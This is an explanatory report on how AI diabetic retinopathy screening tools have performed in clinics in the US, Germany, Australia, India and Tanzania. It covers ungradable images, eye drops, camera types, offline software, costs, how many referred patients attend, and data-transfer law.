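Cataract explains many of the remaining failures. The researchers left 73 people out of the accuracy figures because the software gave no result or the expert reading was incomplete. Almost half of those 73 had a clouded lens or one the experts could not assess, compared with 10% of the people included.

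Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report the three studies behind the clearances of AEYE-DS, their own company's tool. Novices again took the pictures, under the same rule of three attempts without drops, then three more with them. But AEYE-DS needs only one picture of each eye, centred on the macula. In the first study, which used the same model of table-top camera as the IDx-DR trial, 12% of people needed drops.

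The company reports that more than 99% of people got a result. The first study had 517 participants, but its published percentages imply a total of 466 people, four of whom got no result. The paper says only that a small number of patients could not be screened. Some of the missing 51 may have been left out because they had no expert reading. But any whom staff could not photograph should count as failures, which would raise the share without a result above 1%.

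Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also argue that their tool is more sensitive than IDx-DR, at 93% against about 87%. This is weak evidence, because the 93% comes from only 57 people with the disease and its 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 97%. The IDx-DR researchers recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to find enough disease, so the two studies' patients differed. The fall in eye-drop use, from 24% to 12%, is more convincing because it comes from hundreds of people photographed with the same camera. Asking for half as many pictures probably explains much of the fall, because each flash narrows the pupil for the next picture.

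### Table-top and hand-held cameras

A hand-held camera would suit an office with no spare room if its pictures are good enough. In the second AEYE-DS study, staff photographed 317 of the same people again with a hand-held Optomed Aurora. The third study used the Aurora on 362 new patients at five US sites. Accuracy, the need for drops and the share of people without a result were all about the same as with the table-top camera.

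The researchers also had three novices photograph the same patients repeatedly, about 20 people for each camera. Results from different operators agreed 98% of the time on the table-top camera and 95% on the hand-held one. That fits the usual view that results from hand-held cameras depend more on the operator, although 20 people is too few to be sure of a three-point difference.

The maker of LumineticsCore had a harder time with a different hand-held camera, the RetinaVue 700. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) adapted the software to this cheaper camera, which takes one picture per eye, covers less of the retina and gives lower contrast. They tested the adapted software on 626 people in eight primary care offices.

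| Tool and camera | Pictures per eye | Needed drops | No result at the end | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, table-top | 2 | 24% | 4% | 87% | 91% |
| LumineticsCore (adapted), hand-held RetinaVue | 1 | 16% | 4% | 82% | 82% |
| AEYE-DS, table-top | 1 | 12% | 1% | 93% | 91% |
| AEYE-DS, hand-held Aurora, first study | 1 | 10% | 1% | 92% | 94% |
| AEYE-DS, hand-held Aurora, second study | 1 | 10% | 1% | 93% | 89% |

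The RetinaVue results were worse mainly because of the camera. Expert readers looking at the same hand-held pictures found 67% of the diseased eyes, while the software found 80%. The software missed 14 of the 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease, and the experts missed the same 14. Most of the damage in these eyes lay outside the area the camera could photograph. According to the paper, none of the 14 eyes needed immediate treatment.

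Abràmoff and his co-authors defend the hand-held camera with a calculation. It finds 81.5% of the people with disease whom it screens, compared with 87.2% for the table-top version, so it finds more disease overall if it reaches at least 7% more people (87.2 / 81.5 = 1.07). That gain looks easy when so many patients go unscreened, but the calculation assumes that clinics buying the cheaper hand-held camera would otherwise have had no camera. A clinic that could afford either would find less disease with the hand-held one.

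The hand-held Aurora matched a table-top camera in one company's studies, but the hand-held RetinaVue fell short in another's. Developers therefore can't assume that all hand-held cameras perform alike, and a tool's clearance on one camera doesn't show how well it will work with another.

### What happens without drops

In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested these tools on photographs taken without eye drops. They photographed 1,716 patients at a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany, between 2020 and 2023, and ran the pictures through IDx-DR and RetCAD, a tool sold in Europe. An ophthalmologist then examined every patient's eyes after dilation, so the researchers knew who had the disease.

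Staff could not get any picture of 98 patients (5.7%), so neither tool could assess them. IDx-DR also requires four pictures, two of each eye, and another 35 patients lacked a full set because they had only one eye or one of the pictures failed. In total, IDx-DR could not assess 7.8% of patients because of missing pictures. RetCAD accepts one to eight pictures per eye and will assess a single eye, so the share it could not assess for this reason stayed at 5.7%.

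Picture quality made a much bigger difference than missing pictures. IDx-DR rejected the pictures of another 438 patients (25.5%). RetCAD marked 120 patients' pictures as too poor but still gave each patient a score.

IDx-DR rejected the images of 28% of German patients who had a complete set. In the American trial, 27% of patients had no result after three attempts without drops. The two figures almost match, even though the German patients might have been expected to do worse, since they had had diabetes for 17 years on average and some were children, for whom the tool is not meant. This suggests that a clinic using the tool without drops should plan for about a quarter of its patients to leave without a result.

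Poschkamp and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the centre referred everyone who got a positive result or no result. They did this for IDx-DR, for RetCAD at its maker's setting, and for RetCAD at a much lower referral threshold that they chose themselves.

| Out of 1,716 patients | IDx-DR | RetCAD, maker's setting | RetCAD, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No result | 571 | 98 | 98 |
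| Referred to an ophthalmologist | 900 | 369 | 766 |
| More than mild DR, cleared by mistake | 18 | 80 | 15 |

IDx-DR was the safer of the two tools as sold, because it cleared only 18 people who had the disease. But 571 of its 900 referrals were people whose eyes it had not assessed. RetCAD, as sold, referred far fewer people to the eye clinic but missed four times as many people with the disease. With the lower threshold, RetCAD referred fewer people than IDx-DR and missed about as many people with the disease.

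Software can score poor pictures and refer people at the slightest sign of disease, instead of rejecting those pictures under a strict quality check. But the researchers chose the referral threshold using the same patients they tested it on, which tends to make the results look better, and they warn that the best threshold may differ elsewhere. RetCAD's maker also ran the analyses for them free of charge.

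The paper puts IDx-DR's sensitivity at 90% for patients with a result and at 53% for all patients. The second figure counts everyone without a result as a missed case, so it does not apply to a programme that refers those people. In this study, 313 patients had more than mild DR and IDx-DR wrongly cleared 18 of them, so such a programme would have referred 94%. The poor photographs would still have meant more work for the eye clinic and unnecessary trips for healthy patients.

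### Massachusetts, Maine and California

Lorch's hospital began without AI. Between June 2021 and January 2023, her team put wide-angle cameras in three community health centres in the Boston area, trained staff who were not photographers to use them, and had ophthalmologists at the hospital read the pictures. Before the programme, 25% to 40% of patients were screened. That share rose by about 7% compared with three similar centres that had no camera. Most of the people screened were new to eye screening, so the programme was not just moving patients from the eye clinic to the health centre.

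People read all of these pictures, so the gain came from having a camera nearby. AI could still make the service faster and cheaper to run. The programme has since grown to more than 20 sites, many of which use LumineticsCore with Topcon cameras.

Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports results from the AI sites that Grayson Armstrong, an ophthalmologist at the same hospital, presented at the American Academy of Ophthalmology's meeting in October 2026. Over three years, the team used grants to install AI cameras in 20 clinics that each had at least 500 patients with diabetes. The software gave a result within 30 seconds, so the internet connection was not an obstacle. Staff have done just over 4,000 examinations, and 72% produced images good enough for a result.

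The other 28%, about 1,100 examinations, ended without a result. That is almost exactly the share that failed without drops in Germany and in the first part of the American trial. Bonavitacola's report does not mention drops, but the simplest explanation is that these clinics seldom used them. Armstrong put the rate of positive results at 18%, which is at most 720 people. If the clinics refer both groups, they send more patients to the eye clinic for poor photographs than for positive results.

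Many referred patients don't attend their appointments. In the earlier programme, staff phoned people with positive results three times and then sent a letter, but Lorch still describes a high no-show rate, though these patients live close to one of the best-known eye hospitals in the country. *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026) summarises an interview in which Armstrong told the *American Journal of Managed Care* that an office with a camera and nobody to refer to is "going to fail". His team made sure each clinic had a referral network before it started.

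A rural practice in Norway, Maine, works on a smaller scale. According to MaineHealth Innovation (2021), the investment arm of the local health system, about 1,300 people with diabetes live in the area, and about 40% of them were not getting the recommended screening. The practice bought a cloud-based EyeArt system, and staff screen up to 10 people a week, either at the end of an ordinary appointment or in separate sessions. At that rate, they would need about a year to screen the roughly 520 people who had been missing out. Because screening is meant to be yearly, they would then have to start again, with no capacity left for anyone else.

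According to *Can AI Help Scale Eye Screening, Equitably?*, Dugas's (2025) report for the company, Sutter Health, a larger network in northern California, had AI cameras in 28 primary care offices by January 2025.

Unlike these programmes, a trial at San Ysidro Health, which runs clinics for low-income patients in San Diego County, assigns patients to AI screening at random. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The researchers, some of whom work for Eyenuk, plan to enrol 848 people at two clinics. Half get EyeArt screening on the day they join, and half get the usual referral to an eye specialist. About 59% of the clinics' patients had completed a screening in the previous year, and the researchers hope to raise that to 69%.

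Research assistants take the photographs after two days of training, compared with four hours in the IDx-DR trial. If three attempts fail, the result counts as ungradable and the patient gets an urgent referral to an ophthalmologist, which staff process within 72 hours. Patients with a positive result get a referral to a retina specialist within 24 hours, and those with a negative result come back in a year.

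Under the published workflow, patients go straight to referral after the third failure, without trying eye drops first. EyeArt gave a result for more than 97% of eyes in its pivotal trial, mostly without drops, so the number of failures may be small. If it failed as often as IDx-DR did before drops, about 110 of the 424 people in the AI group would need the trip that the camera was meant to spare them.

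The paper is a protocol and contains no results. A higher screening rate in the AI group would be unsurprising, because those patients are photographed during the visit at which they enrol. The researchers are also recording the number of failed attempts, the time each patient spends in front of the camera, and whether referred patients complete their appointments. Other clinics can learn more from these figures. The trial pays for extra staff to explain the screening and help patients book appointments, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary clinics would not have this help.

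### Australia

Australian researchers tried a similar approach in general practices and in endocrinology clinics, which treat diabetes and other hormone disorders. Joseph, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening*, enrolled 863 people at five sites between August 2021 and June 2023. They offered screening to adults with diabetes and to anyone aged 50 or over who was there for another reason. The camera did not require eye drops, and the software analysed the pictures immediately. Staff referred anyone with referable DR or an ungradable picture to an eye-care professional.

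The Australian tool classed 13.4% of the pictures as ungradable, while human graders rejected 15.6%. Accepting more pictures spares some patients a trip. In the Indian data, Google's tool rejected more pictures than the doctors did. The Australian tool had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 96%, so it missed about one case in six. Accepting poorer pictures may have lowered its sensitivity, but the trial did not test this.

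The Australian failure rate is about half that of the Massachusetts clinics, although the patients were 63 years old on average. The trial used a different tool, and research staff tend to take more care than a busy receptionist. More than one picture in eight was still unusable, even in a funded study in a rich country. About 85% of patients and staff said they were highly satisfied.

### What a clinic pays in time and money

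The equipment is a fixed cost, and most of these clinics do not use it much. The ACEHP Almanac's *Revolutionizing diabetic retinopathy screening*, a digest for people who run medical training, summarises an American programme that has sent 198 AI cameras to five health systems since 2020. Those systems care for more than 150,000 people with diabetes and have done just over 20,000 screenings, or about 100 per camera. The Massachusetts clinics average about 200 each, and the five Australian sites managed about two patients a week.

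If a camera and its software cost a clinic $10,000 a year (an invented figure), the equipment would cost $100 per screening at 100 patients a year, $20 at the Maine practice's 500, and $10 at 1,000. Screening more patients may be the cheapest way to lower that cost, but a small clinic with 100 diabetic patients can't do so unless it shares the camera. Diaz and colleagues say the cost of equipment, licences and trained staff could keep smaller centres from copying their trial. Grants have paid for the cameras in Massachusetts, but it is unclear who will pay to replace them.

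Staff time is harder to fund with a grant. Armstrong says that taking the pictures uses time that understaffed clinics often don't have, and Lorch calls the daily routine of a busy practice a significant hurdle. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that AEYE-DS takes one to two minutes per patient and that IDx-DR can take up to 30, but both figures come from a company that sells AEYE-DS. Thirty minutes is a fair figure for the quarter of patients who need drops, but not for the two-thirds whose imaging succeeds on the first attempt. Because AEYE-DS is cloud-based, taking one picture per eye instead of two also halves the upload time.

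Dvey-Aharon and colleagues write that in practice only eye-care providers can give the drops, partly because of the risk to patients with certain kinds of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. But their own studies and the IDx-DR trial used drops in primary care clinics, so an ordinary office can give them with a suitable protocol. A manager who worries about liability, or who has nobody to watch patients while their sight is blurred, may well decide against using drops. That decision leads to many more failed screenings than it appears to.

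### Whether a clinic needs a special room

People who promote these cameras often say that they fit anywhere, and they are right about floor space. Lorch reports that each of the Boston-area health centres found "a closet, hallway, or nook", and that a camera can go in an unused corner. This answers an objection that many practice managers raise first.

The camera needs darkness as well as space. A closet with the door shut is probably the best place in the building for it, and a hallway is one of the worst, since other people need the lights on. None of the programmes has published its failure rate by location, so it is unknown how much of the 28% failure rate in Massachusetts was due to bright corridors and how much to cataracts, narrow pupils or hurried staff.

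The pivotal trials also leave open whether a clinic needs a dedicated dark room. New operators in ordinary offices got a result for at least 96% of patients, but they had dilating drops on hand and could make up to six attempts per person. A clinic that can offer both can probably manage without a dedicated room, but darkness matters more if it doesn't use drops. The simplest test is to photograph the same few dozen patients in the intended corner and in the darkest room available, and count the failures in each.

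## India: software on a phone, and screening in public health centres

Many clinics in rural India lack a reliable internet connection, and some also lose power. One solution is a portable camera built around a phone that also runs the software. Medios AI works this way on a camera made by Remidio, a company in Bengaluru. Divya Rao, Remidio's chief medical officer, says in Healio's *Q&A* (2024) that the phone gives a result in under five seconds. The software in the Massachusetts clinics gave one within 30 seconds.

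### How the software fits on a phone

An offline tool can use the same neural networks as a cloud-based one and will then give the same results, because only the location of the calculation changes. Medios AI runs on the phone's graphics chip, which is normally used for games and video but also handles the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks well.

*Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy (SMART)* explains that one of the two networks that detect disease analyses each photograph with its contrast boosted, while the other analyses the unaltered photograph. If the combined result is positive for any photograph, the software recommends referring the patient. Four photographs therefore give four chances of a false alarm. If each photograph of a healthy eye had a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the software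 would refer about 8% of healthy people.

Phones have less memory and computing power than servers, so developers often choose smaller networks for them. Kazmi, Imran and colleagues (2026), in *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience in convolution neural network*, measured the resulting loss in performance. They trained a small network, MobileNetV2, and a larger one, CvT, on the same collection of mostly American retinal photographs, then tested both on nine other collections from different countries and cameras. The download times in the table are calculated from the file sizes.

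| | MobileNetV2 | CvT |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 14 megabytes | 119 megabytes |
| Time per image on an ordinary processor | 0.2 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Time to download at 0.2 megabits per second | 9 minutes | 79 minutes |
| Accuracy on the original collection | 86% | 91% |
| Average accuracy on the nine others | 78% | 87% |

For a patient with four photographs, the larger network takes about two seconds longer, which hardly matters when photographing the eyes takes minutes. Its size matters more when a clinic with a poor connection has to download an update. But the smaller network lost more accuracy on unfamiliar photographs, and a new clinic's photographs are always somewhat unfamiliar. Neither network is the one in Medios AI, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but don't measure that product's accuracy.

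The SMART study tested Medios AI at a diabetes hospital in Bangalore in 2018. A trained technician photographed patients without eye drops, and five retina specialists graded the pictures. Among 900 people, the software had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92.5% for referable DR. It flagged 239 people, of whom about 187 had referable DR and 23 had mild DR. It missed about 14 with referable DR.

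The hospital was an easier setting than a village clinic. The researchers left out eyes with cataracts too dense to photograph, and they kept enrolling people until they had 900 with gradable photographs. The study so measures how well the software reads good photographs, but not how many people in an ordinary clinic would go home without a result.

### What a clinic gives up by working offline

Medios AI gets its updates through the phone's app store, so a phone that rarely connects to the internet keeps the old version and any faults in it. Clinics in the same district may then run different versions for months. A programme needs to record the version with each result so that it can identify patients screened with faulty software.

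Errors are also harder to notice with offline phones, because nobody outside the clinic sees them until someone collects the data. The operator of a central server could see that the share of photographs rejected at one clinic had jumped from 10% to 40%, and call to ask whether the lens is dirty.

An offline clinic can't ask a distant specialist to look at a doubtful photograph during the visit. If the only copy of a photograph is on a phone and the phone is lost, next year's grader can't use the photograph for comparison. Rao presents local storage as an advantage because it lowers the risk of a data breach, saves cloud fees and avoids a single point of failure. This is partly right, since a breach of a central server could expose everyone in the programme, while a stolen phone exposes only the people photographed with it.

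Uploading the photographs later recovers much of this. The phone gives its result in the clinic, stores the photographs, and uploads them when it next has a connection. In the SMART study, staff uploaded anonymous copies to a cloud server, where the specialists graded them. A worker who screens eight people a day, with 12 megabytes of photographs each, has 96 megabytes to send. At 0.2 megabits per second, that takes just over an hour, so the upload can run overnight. The programme then has a central archive, specialists can review a sample, and the developer can see how many photographs each phone rejects.

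But by the time a specialist finds a case the software missed, the patient has gone home, so the clinic needs a way to reach them. Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, report on 136 older people in Punjab, northern India, who had not followed up a referral. Researchers could not reach 31 of them (23%) because of wrong numbers, switched-off phones or unanswered calls. A programme with similar contact details would fail to reach nearly one in four of the patients its specialists wanted to recall.

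### Testing three tools in Punjab's health centres

Most Indian research on these tools has taken place in hospitals. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested several in the public clinics where they might do the most good. They invited five companies with cloud-based tools. One company declined, and a tool with FDA authorisation dropped out because it flagged too many healthy people. The remaining three came from Leben Care, Retinal AI Diagnostic Software and SigTuple, but the published results aren't matched to named tools.

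Between March and June 2021, optometrists, who are eye-care workers but not doctors, photographed the eyes of 250 people with diabetes for the study. Of these people, 182 attended a primary health centre (a small public clinic that serves a group of villages) in Khizrabad. The other 68 were patients at a teaching hospital's hormone and diabetes clinic in Chandigarh. After 15 days of training, the optometrists took two photographs of each eye without eye drops, using a low-cost table-top camera, the Forus 3Nethra Classic.

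All three tools read the same photographs, so differences in their results came from the software. Human graders found some DR in 133 of the 484 eyes they could grade. One tool detected 130 of these but correctly cleared only 50 of the 351 eyes without DR, so it would have sent almost everyone to hospital. Another detected only 60% of the eyes with DR. The researchers chose the third, AI-3, because its specificity was 96%, though it detected only 68% of the eyes with DR.

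AI-3's maker then spent four months training it to grade severity, detect macular oedema and follow referral guidelines. The researchers built it into the camera and tried it for two weeks, which led them to improve the internet connection, speed up the results and store the data on a government server. From February to June 2022, an optometrist employed by the health system used it in Moga, another district of Punjab, at the community health centre (a larger public clinic) in Badhani Kalan.

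| AI-3 | Primary health centre and hospital clinic, 2021 | Community health centre, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 250 | 343 |
| Eyes photographed | 500 | 686 |
| Average age | 54 | 58 |
| Eyes that human graders could not grade | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Eyes that the software rejected | 0% | 0.6% |
| Any DR: sensitivity / specificity | 68% / 96% | 65% / 99.6% (corrected) |
| Referable DR: sensitivity / specificity | not measured | 79% / 98% |
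| Macular oedema: sensitivity | not measured | 26% |

Duggal and colleagues appear to have swapped the 2022 sensitivity and specificity for any DR, which they give as 99.6% and 64.7%. The software found DR in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189, so the software can't have detected nearly all the cases. The numbers fit if the two labels are switched. The researchers credit retraining for a large rise in sensitivity and suggest that cataracts lowered the specificity, but with the labels corrected, sensitivity hardly changed and specificity rose slightly.

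More seriously, the software detected macular oedema in only nine of the 34 eyes that had it. An ordinary photograph shows the swelling only indirectly, through yellowish deposits left by leaking vessels. A patient whose only sign of disease is a few deposits near the macula could leave this clinic with a clear result and still need injections.

The results for photograph quality differed between the sites partly because patients at the community health centre were older. Of the 50 eyes that the graders could not grade, 21 had cataracts. Google's tool in Thailand and India rejected many photographs that specialists could read, but AI-3 accepted almost everything and gave a result for 46 of these 50 eyes. A rejection would at least have sent the people with cataracts to an eye clinic, where a surgeon could treat them.

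The software and the optometrists who took the pictures also changed between the two rounds. The researchers compared the software with one ophthalmologist's grading in 2021 and with a verdict agreed by several graders in 2022. Because of these differences, the study can't show how much the type of clinic mattered.

Duggal and colleagues report that uncontrolled lighting and power problems made 26% of images ungradable. German and American clinics lost about the same share without eye drops. The team then set up dark rooms with sealed windows, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes, and made the equipment steadier. The share of gradable images rose to 95.6%, still without drops. Because the team made these changes together, darkness may not explain the whole improvement, but the result suggests that a clinic can avoid most ungradable images without drops.

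### Portable cameras and the people who use them

*Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Approaches in Developing Countries*, a 2025 review by Indonesian researchers, combines 21 studies of AI screening in low- and middle-income countries. The pooled sensitivity for referable DR was 93% and the specificity was 90%. Portable and phone-based cameras had somewhat higher sensitivity and slightly lower specificity than desktop cameras.

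This is encouraging for clinics that can't afford a desktop camera, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The cameras were tested in different studies on different patients, and about 40% of the studies reviewed may have chosen their patients in a way that biased the results. The pooled figures also exclude ungradable photographs, and poor photographs are the main weakness of portable cameras. In one reviewed study, handheld cameras produced ungradable images for 15% to 38% of eyes without pupil-dilating drops, depending on the device.

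"Non-specialist" can mean the person who takes the photograph or the person who reads it. The review covers two studies of doctors without eye training who read photographs. In one, four family doctors agreed moderately to well with a retina specialist on who had DR. Two general ophthalmologists who read the same photographs found DR in 29% and 46% of eyes, against the specialist's 42%, so eye doctors disagreed too. In the other, the Sri Lankan study of eye drops, the doctors' specificity for referable DR rose from 72–77% without drops to about 95% with them, because poor photographs had led them to refer many healthy people.

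The SMART paper describes a similar pattern with the Medios AI software. At community screening sessions, a health worker gave 231 people eye drops and photographed their eyes with the Remidio camera. The software detected everyone with referable DR, with a specificity of 88%. When the researchers included photographs that had failed the software's quality check, it still detected all of them, but specificity fell to 82%. So a health worker can take adequate photographs with this camera, at least with drops, though 231 people is a small sample for concluding that the software misses no one.

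*Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* (Chauhan, Vale and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that took the same equipment into people's homes. The trial ran from February 2023 to January 2024 in Boothgarh, a rural part of Mohali district in Punjab, with 200 people in each of three groups. One group went to a local health centre, where an optometrist photographed their eyes with a table-top camera and human graders read the pictures. An optometrist visited the second group at home with the Remidio camera and offline software. The third group got advice and a referral but no photographs.

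| | Health centre, table-top camera | Home, portable camera |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people who declined | 40% | 13% |
| Total time per person | 28 minutes | 48 minutes |
| People screened per day | 12 | 8 |

At these rates, a programme that invites 100 people to the health centre screens 60 of them in five working days. If it visits them at home, it screens 87 in about 11 days. Each extra day therefore reaches four or five people who would not have come to the centre. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the optometrist could do with the time. The groups came from different villages, so some of the difference in refusals may not be due to the method, although distance was the most common reason people gave for not going to the centre.

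In the health centre, the team could control the light. They blocked the windows with boards and black paper, painted the walls and ceiling matte black, hung floor-length curtains, and used a free phone app to check that no light reached the camera. These measures are inexpensive, but an optometrist visiting a home can't alter a room this way, and taking the photographs took longer in homes.

The software's speed made little difference to the patients in this trial. Medios AI produced its results immediately, but village health workers delivered the printed reports within seven days, as they did for the group whose photographs were graded by people. Human graders also checked all the software's readings, as specialists had in Thailand. An offline tool can save patients a week of waiting only if someone at the screening has the authority to give them the result.

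### Paperwork and cables

A team in Nepal noticed similar delays when it tested AI screening for eye and ear disease. *From Development to Deployment of AI-assisted Telehealth and Screening* (Shakya, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) describes a busy screening camp and a primary care centre where staff had always used paper forms. The researchers ran the software alongside the normal service, without letting it affect referrals, so that they could find problems safely.

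Most of the problems had little to do with the neural network. Staff spent a long time entering patients' details before they could take a picture. The first version of the digital form made every field compulsory, and the team added drop-down menus and automatic completion only after seeing it used at the camp. The portable eye camera could not send its pictures directly to the software, so staff copied them to a laptop with a USB cable, which often added several minutes per patient. At three minutes each, copying would take five hours at a camp that sees 100 people. A phone that both takes the pictures and runs the software avoids that step, which may be as useful to a busy clinic as working without the internet.

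Staff still liked getting immediate feedback. The eye software they tried looked for glaucoma, not DR, and the team had trained it on a public collection of photographs. Its accuracy fell from 92% on that collection to 84% on pictures from the team's own portable camera. The local test covered only 60 patients, but Kazmi and colleagues also found a drop in accuracy for DR. The Nepalese team recommends using such models to plan the work and train staff, not as finished products.

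### Indian hospitals and clinics in 2026

Phone-based screening is now an ordinary product in India. Ada Derana's *India turns to AI to improve healthcare access* (2026), a report by the broadcaster CNA, describes health workers from the Shantilal Shanghvi Eye Institute in Mumbai using Remidio's tool to find people in nearby slums who need an eye doctor. Radhika Krishnan, the hospital's head of public health, says people with less training can now do the first assessment. She also says health workers and doctors have to trust the software before they will use it, so the hospital wants tools with published validation studies.

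Remidio charges about $3,700 for the camera and $1,500 a year for unlimited scans. If the camera lasts five years, the equipment costs $2,240 a year. That is about $1.10 per person if a worker screens 2,000 people a year, or $22 if a clinic screens 100. At high volumes, the optometrist's 48 minutes probably cost more than the equipment.

*The Future of Health, Through the Eye* (2026), a profile on the website of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, gives Remidio's own account of its growth. More than 450 Indian health centres use the company's devices, and a programme with Kerala's state government has grown from 10 centres to 243. Some centres used the equipment less than planned, so Remidio set up a public health team to train staff and encourage use. The company also reports reaching 16 million people in 55 countries and passing 1,000 devices. That would mean up to 16,000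 people per device, so the 16 million figure is best treated as rough.

Public programmes using other software are at an earlier stage. Wadhwani AI, an Indian institute that develops AI for public services, had screened about 5,600 people in nine states by July 2025. In December 2025, the armed forces' medical service, the health ministry and a leading eye centre in Delhi launched a community screening programme. Trained medical officers, nurses and healthcare assistants do the screening, according to New Kerala's *India's AI Eye-Screening*.

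### Eye doctors within reach

Under the December 2025 programme, patients with sight-threatening disease go to retina specialists at designated district hospitals, according to Asianet Newsable's *India launches first AI-based screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. This depends on those hospitals having retina specialists. In the Boothgarh trial, the district hospital provided ophthalmologists, but patients who needed a retina specialist had to go to the teaching hospital in Chandigarh.

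Rao estimates that India has one ophthalmologist for every 150,000 people, or about seven per million, roughly a fifth of the world average. Remidio estimates that 6 million Indians with diabetes may need eye injections and that fewer than 1 million get them. Both of Remidio's figures come from a company that sells screening, but if they are even roughly right, millions of people aren't getting treatment they need.

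Few referred patients in the Boothgarh area went to hospital, although Boothgarh is only 14 km from the district hospital and 17 km from the teaching hospital. Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues followed 390 people aged 60 or over whom AI tools had screened in Boothgarh homes or at the Moga health centre during the COVID-19 pandemic. The tools' results led to 159 referrals, but only 23 people (14%) went to any health facility. Nine of them went to the district hospital, where the researchers had sent them. If everyone the researchers could not reach by phone had also gone, attendance would still have been only 34%.

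The pandemic kept some people away, but other reasons would apply in any year. By phone, 21 people said they had no family member to help them, 17 believed their eyes were fine, 14 were busy with the harvest and only two named distance. In longer interviews, patients and health workers also described poor public transport, long queues at the big hospitals and injections that people could not afford. Video consultations might have saved some patients the trip, but health workers said the calls often failed because there were too few specialists and the village internet was unreliable.

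Of the patients Duggal and colleagues screened at the Moga centre, 64 got a referral and nine of them acted on it. Five of those nine went to a facility that had no eye service.

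## Tanzania: choosing software that works offline

Remidio makes both the camera and the software that optometrists carried into homes in Punjab. A screening team in northern Tanzania already had a camera and needed software from another company that would work with it in hospitals with little or no internet. The team came from the International Centre for Eye Health in London, the health ministry and Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre, a referral hospital in Moshi. *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team chose the software.

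Tanzania has 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, or about 50 for a population of more than 60 million. From 2010 to 2020, a mobile team toured the diabetes clinics of the Kilimanjaro region, photographed patients' eyes and took the pictures back to Moshi on a laptop. A doctor training in ophthalmology graded them, usually a few weeks later, and staff then texted or phoned the patients. Only 42% of those referred went to the eye clinic.

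Tanzania has no widely available postal service, and many older, poorer people there have little access to a phone, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024), the plan for a randomised trial of the new tool. The team therefore wanted software that could give patients a result before they went home.

### Approval from abroad and a camera already in use

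Tanzania had no system for approving AI medical devices. The team hoped to extend AI screening across the country later, so it considered only tools with a European CE mark or authorisation from the US FDA. This was sensible, but a CE mark does not guarantee published evidence of a tool's accuracy. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues found 36 approved AI products that analyse eye images, most of them for DR, with 35 approved in the EU and three in the United States. Seven had no published evidence of how well they performed.

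The tool the team eventually chose, SELENA+ from the Singapore company EyRIS, also had approval in South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The South African approval probably adds little, because the country's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, had not yet begun registering individual devices, according to its *Communication to Industry AI Medical devices* (2025). Rwanda, which borders Tanzania, has since issued its own rules, the Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025).

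The software also had to be licensed for the programme's camera, a Topcon NW8, because some approvals cover only named cameras. The weaker American results with the hand-held RetinaVue show why this restriction makes sense. A programme that picks its software first may have to buy a new camera and retrain its photographer.

### Why a good connection would not have been enough

The team knew that slow connections had held up Google's tool in Thailand, and its own programme worked in rural district hospitals with limited internet. It therefore ruled out any tool that could not run offline.

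Tanzanian data law also ruled out most of the same tools. Cleland and colleagues explain that clinical data and images may not leave the country without a formal data transfer agreement. Most companies run their software on servers abroad, so each photograph would leave Tanzania, encrypted or not. The restriction would apply to a city hospital with a fast connection as well as to a village clinic.

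The main statute is now the Government of Tanzania's *Personal Data Protection Act* (2023), which took effect on 1 May 2023, a few weeks after the trial's registered start date. It treats health information as sensitive, and its definition of processing includes automated analysis. A foreign server that grades a Tanzanian patient's photograph is therefore processing sensitive data. The Act allows transfers to countries with adequate data protection if the recipient can show that the transfer is necessary. It also allows some transfers to other countries, for example if the patient consents.

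Regulations from the same year also require a permit to send personal data abroad. According to Clyde & Co's *Legal and compliance requirements for cross-border personal data transfers* (2024), a law firm's guide, the applicant must tell the Personal Data Protection Commission who will receive the data, whose data they are, why the transfer is necessary, how the receiving country will protect the data, and the date and time of the transfer. The applicant also needs a contract with the recipient, or evidence of an international or bilateral agreement on data protection. The recipient may use the data only for the stated purpose and can't pass them on without the Commission's approval.

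These rules suit a single transfer for a research project better than a service that sends photographs all day, because a clinic can't easily tell the Commission in advance which patients will come and when it will upload their images. A software company that rents servers from another firm might need approval for that firm too, and it could not use the photographs to train the next version of its software unless the permit covered training. The Commission and the minister have wide discretion and may refuse even an applicant who meets every condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Tanzania's Personal Information Protection Act*.

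A permit and an agreement could make a cloud-based tool's data transfers lawful, so Cleland and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that such a tool would breach the law. But a screening programme would be taking a risk if its daily work depended on a permit that officials could refuse.

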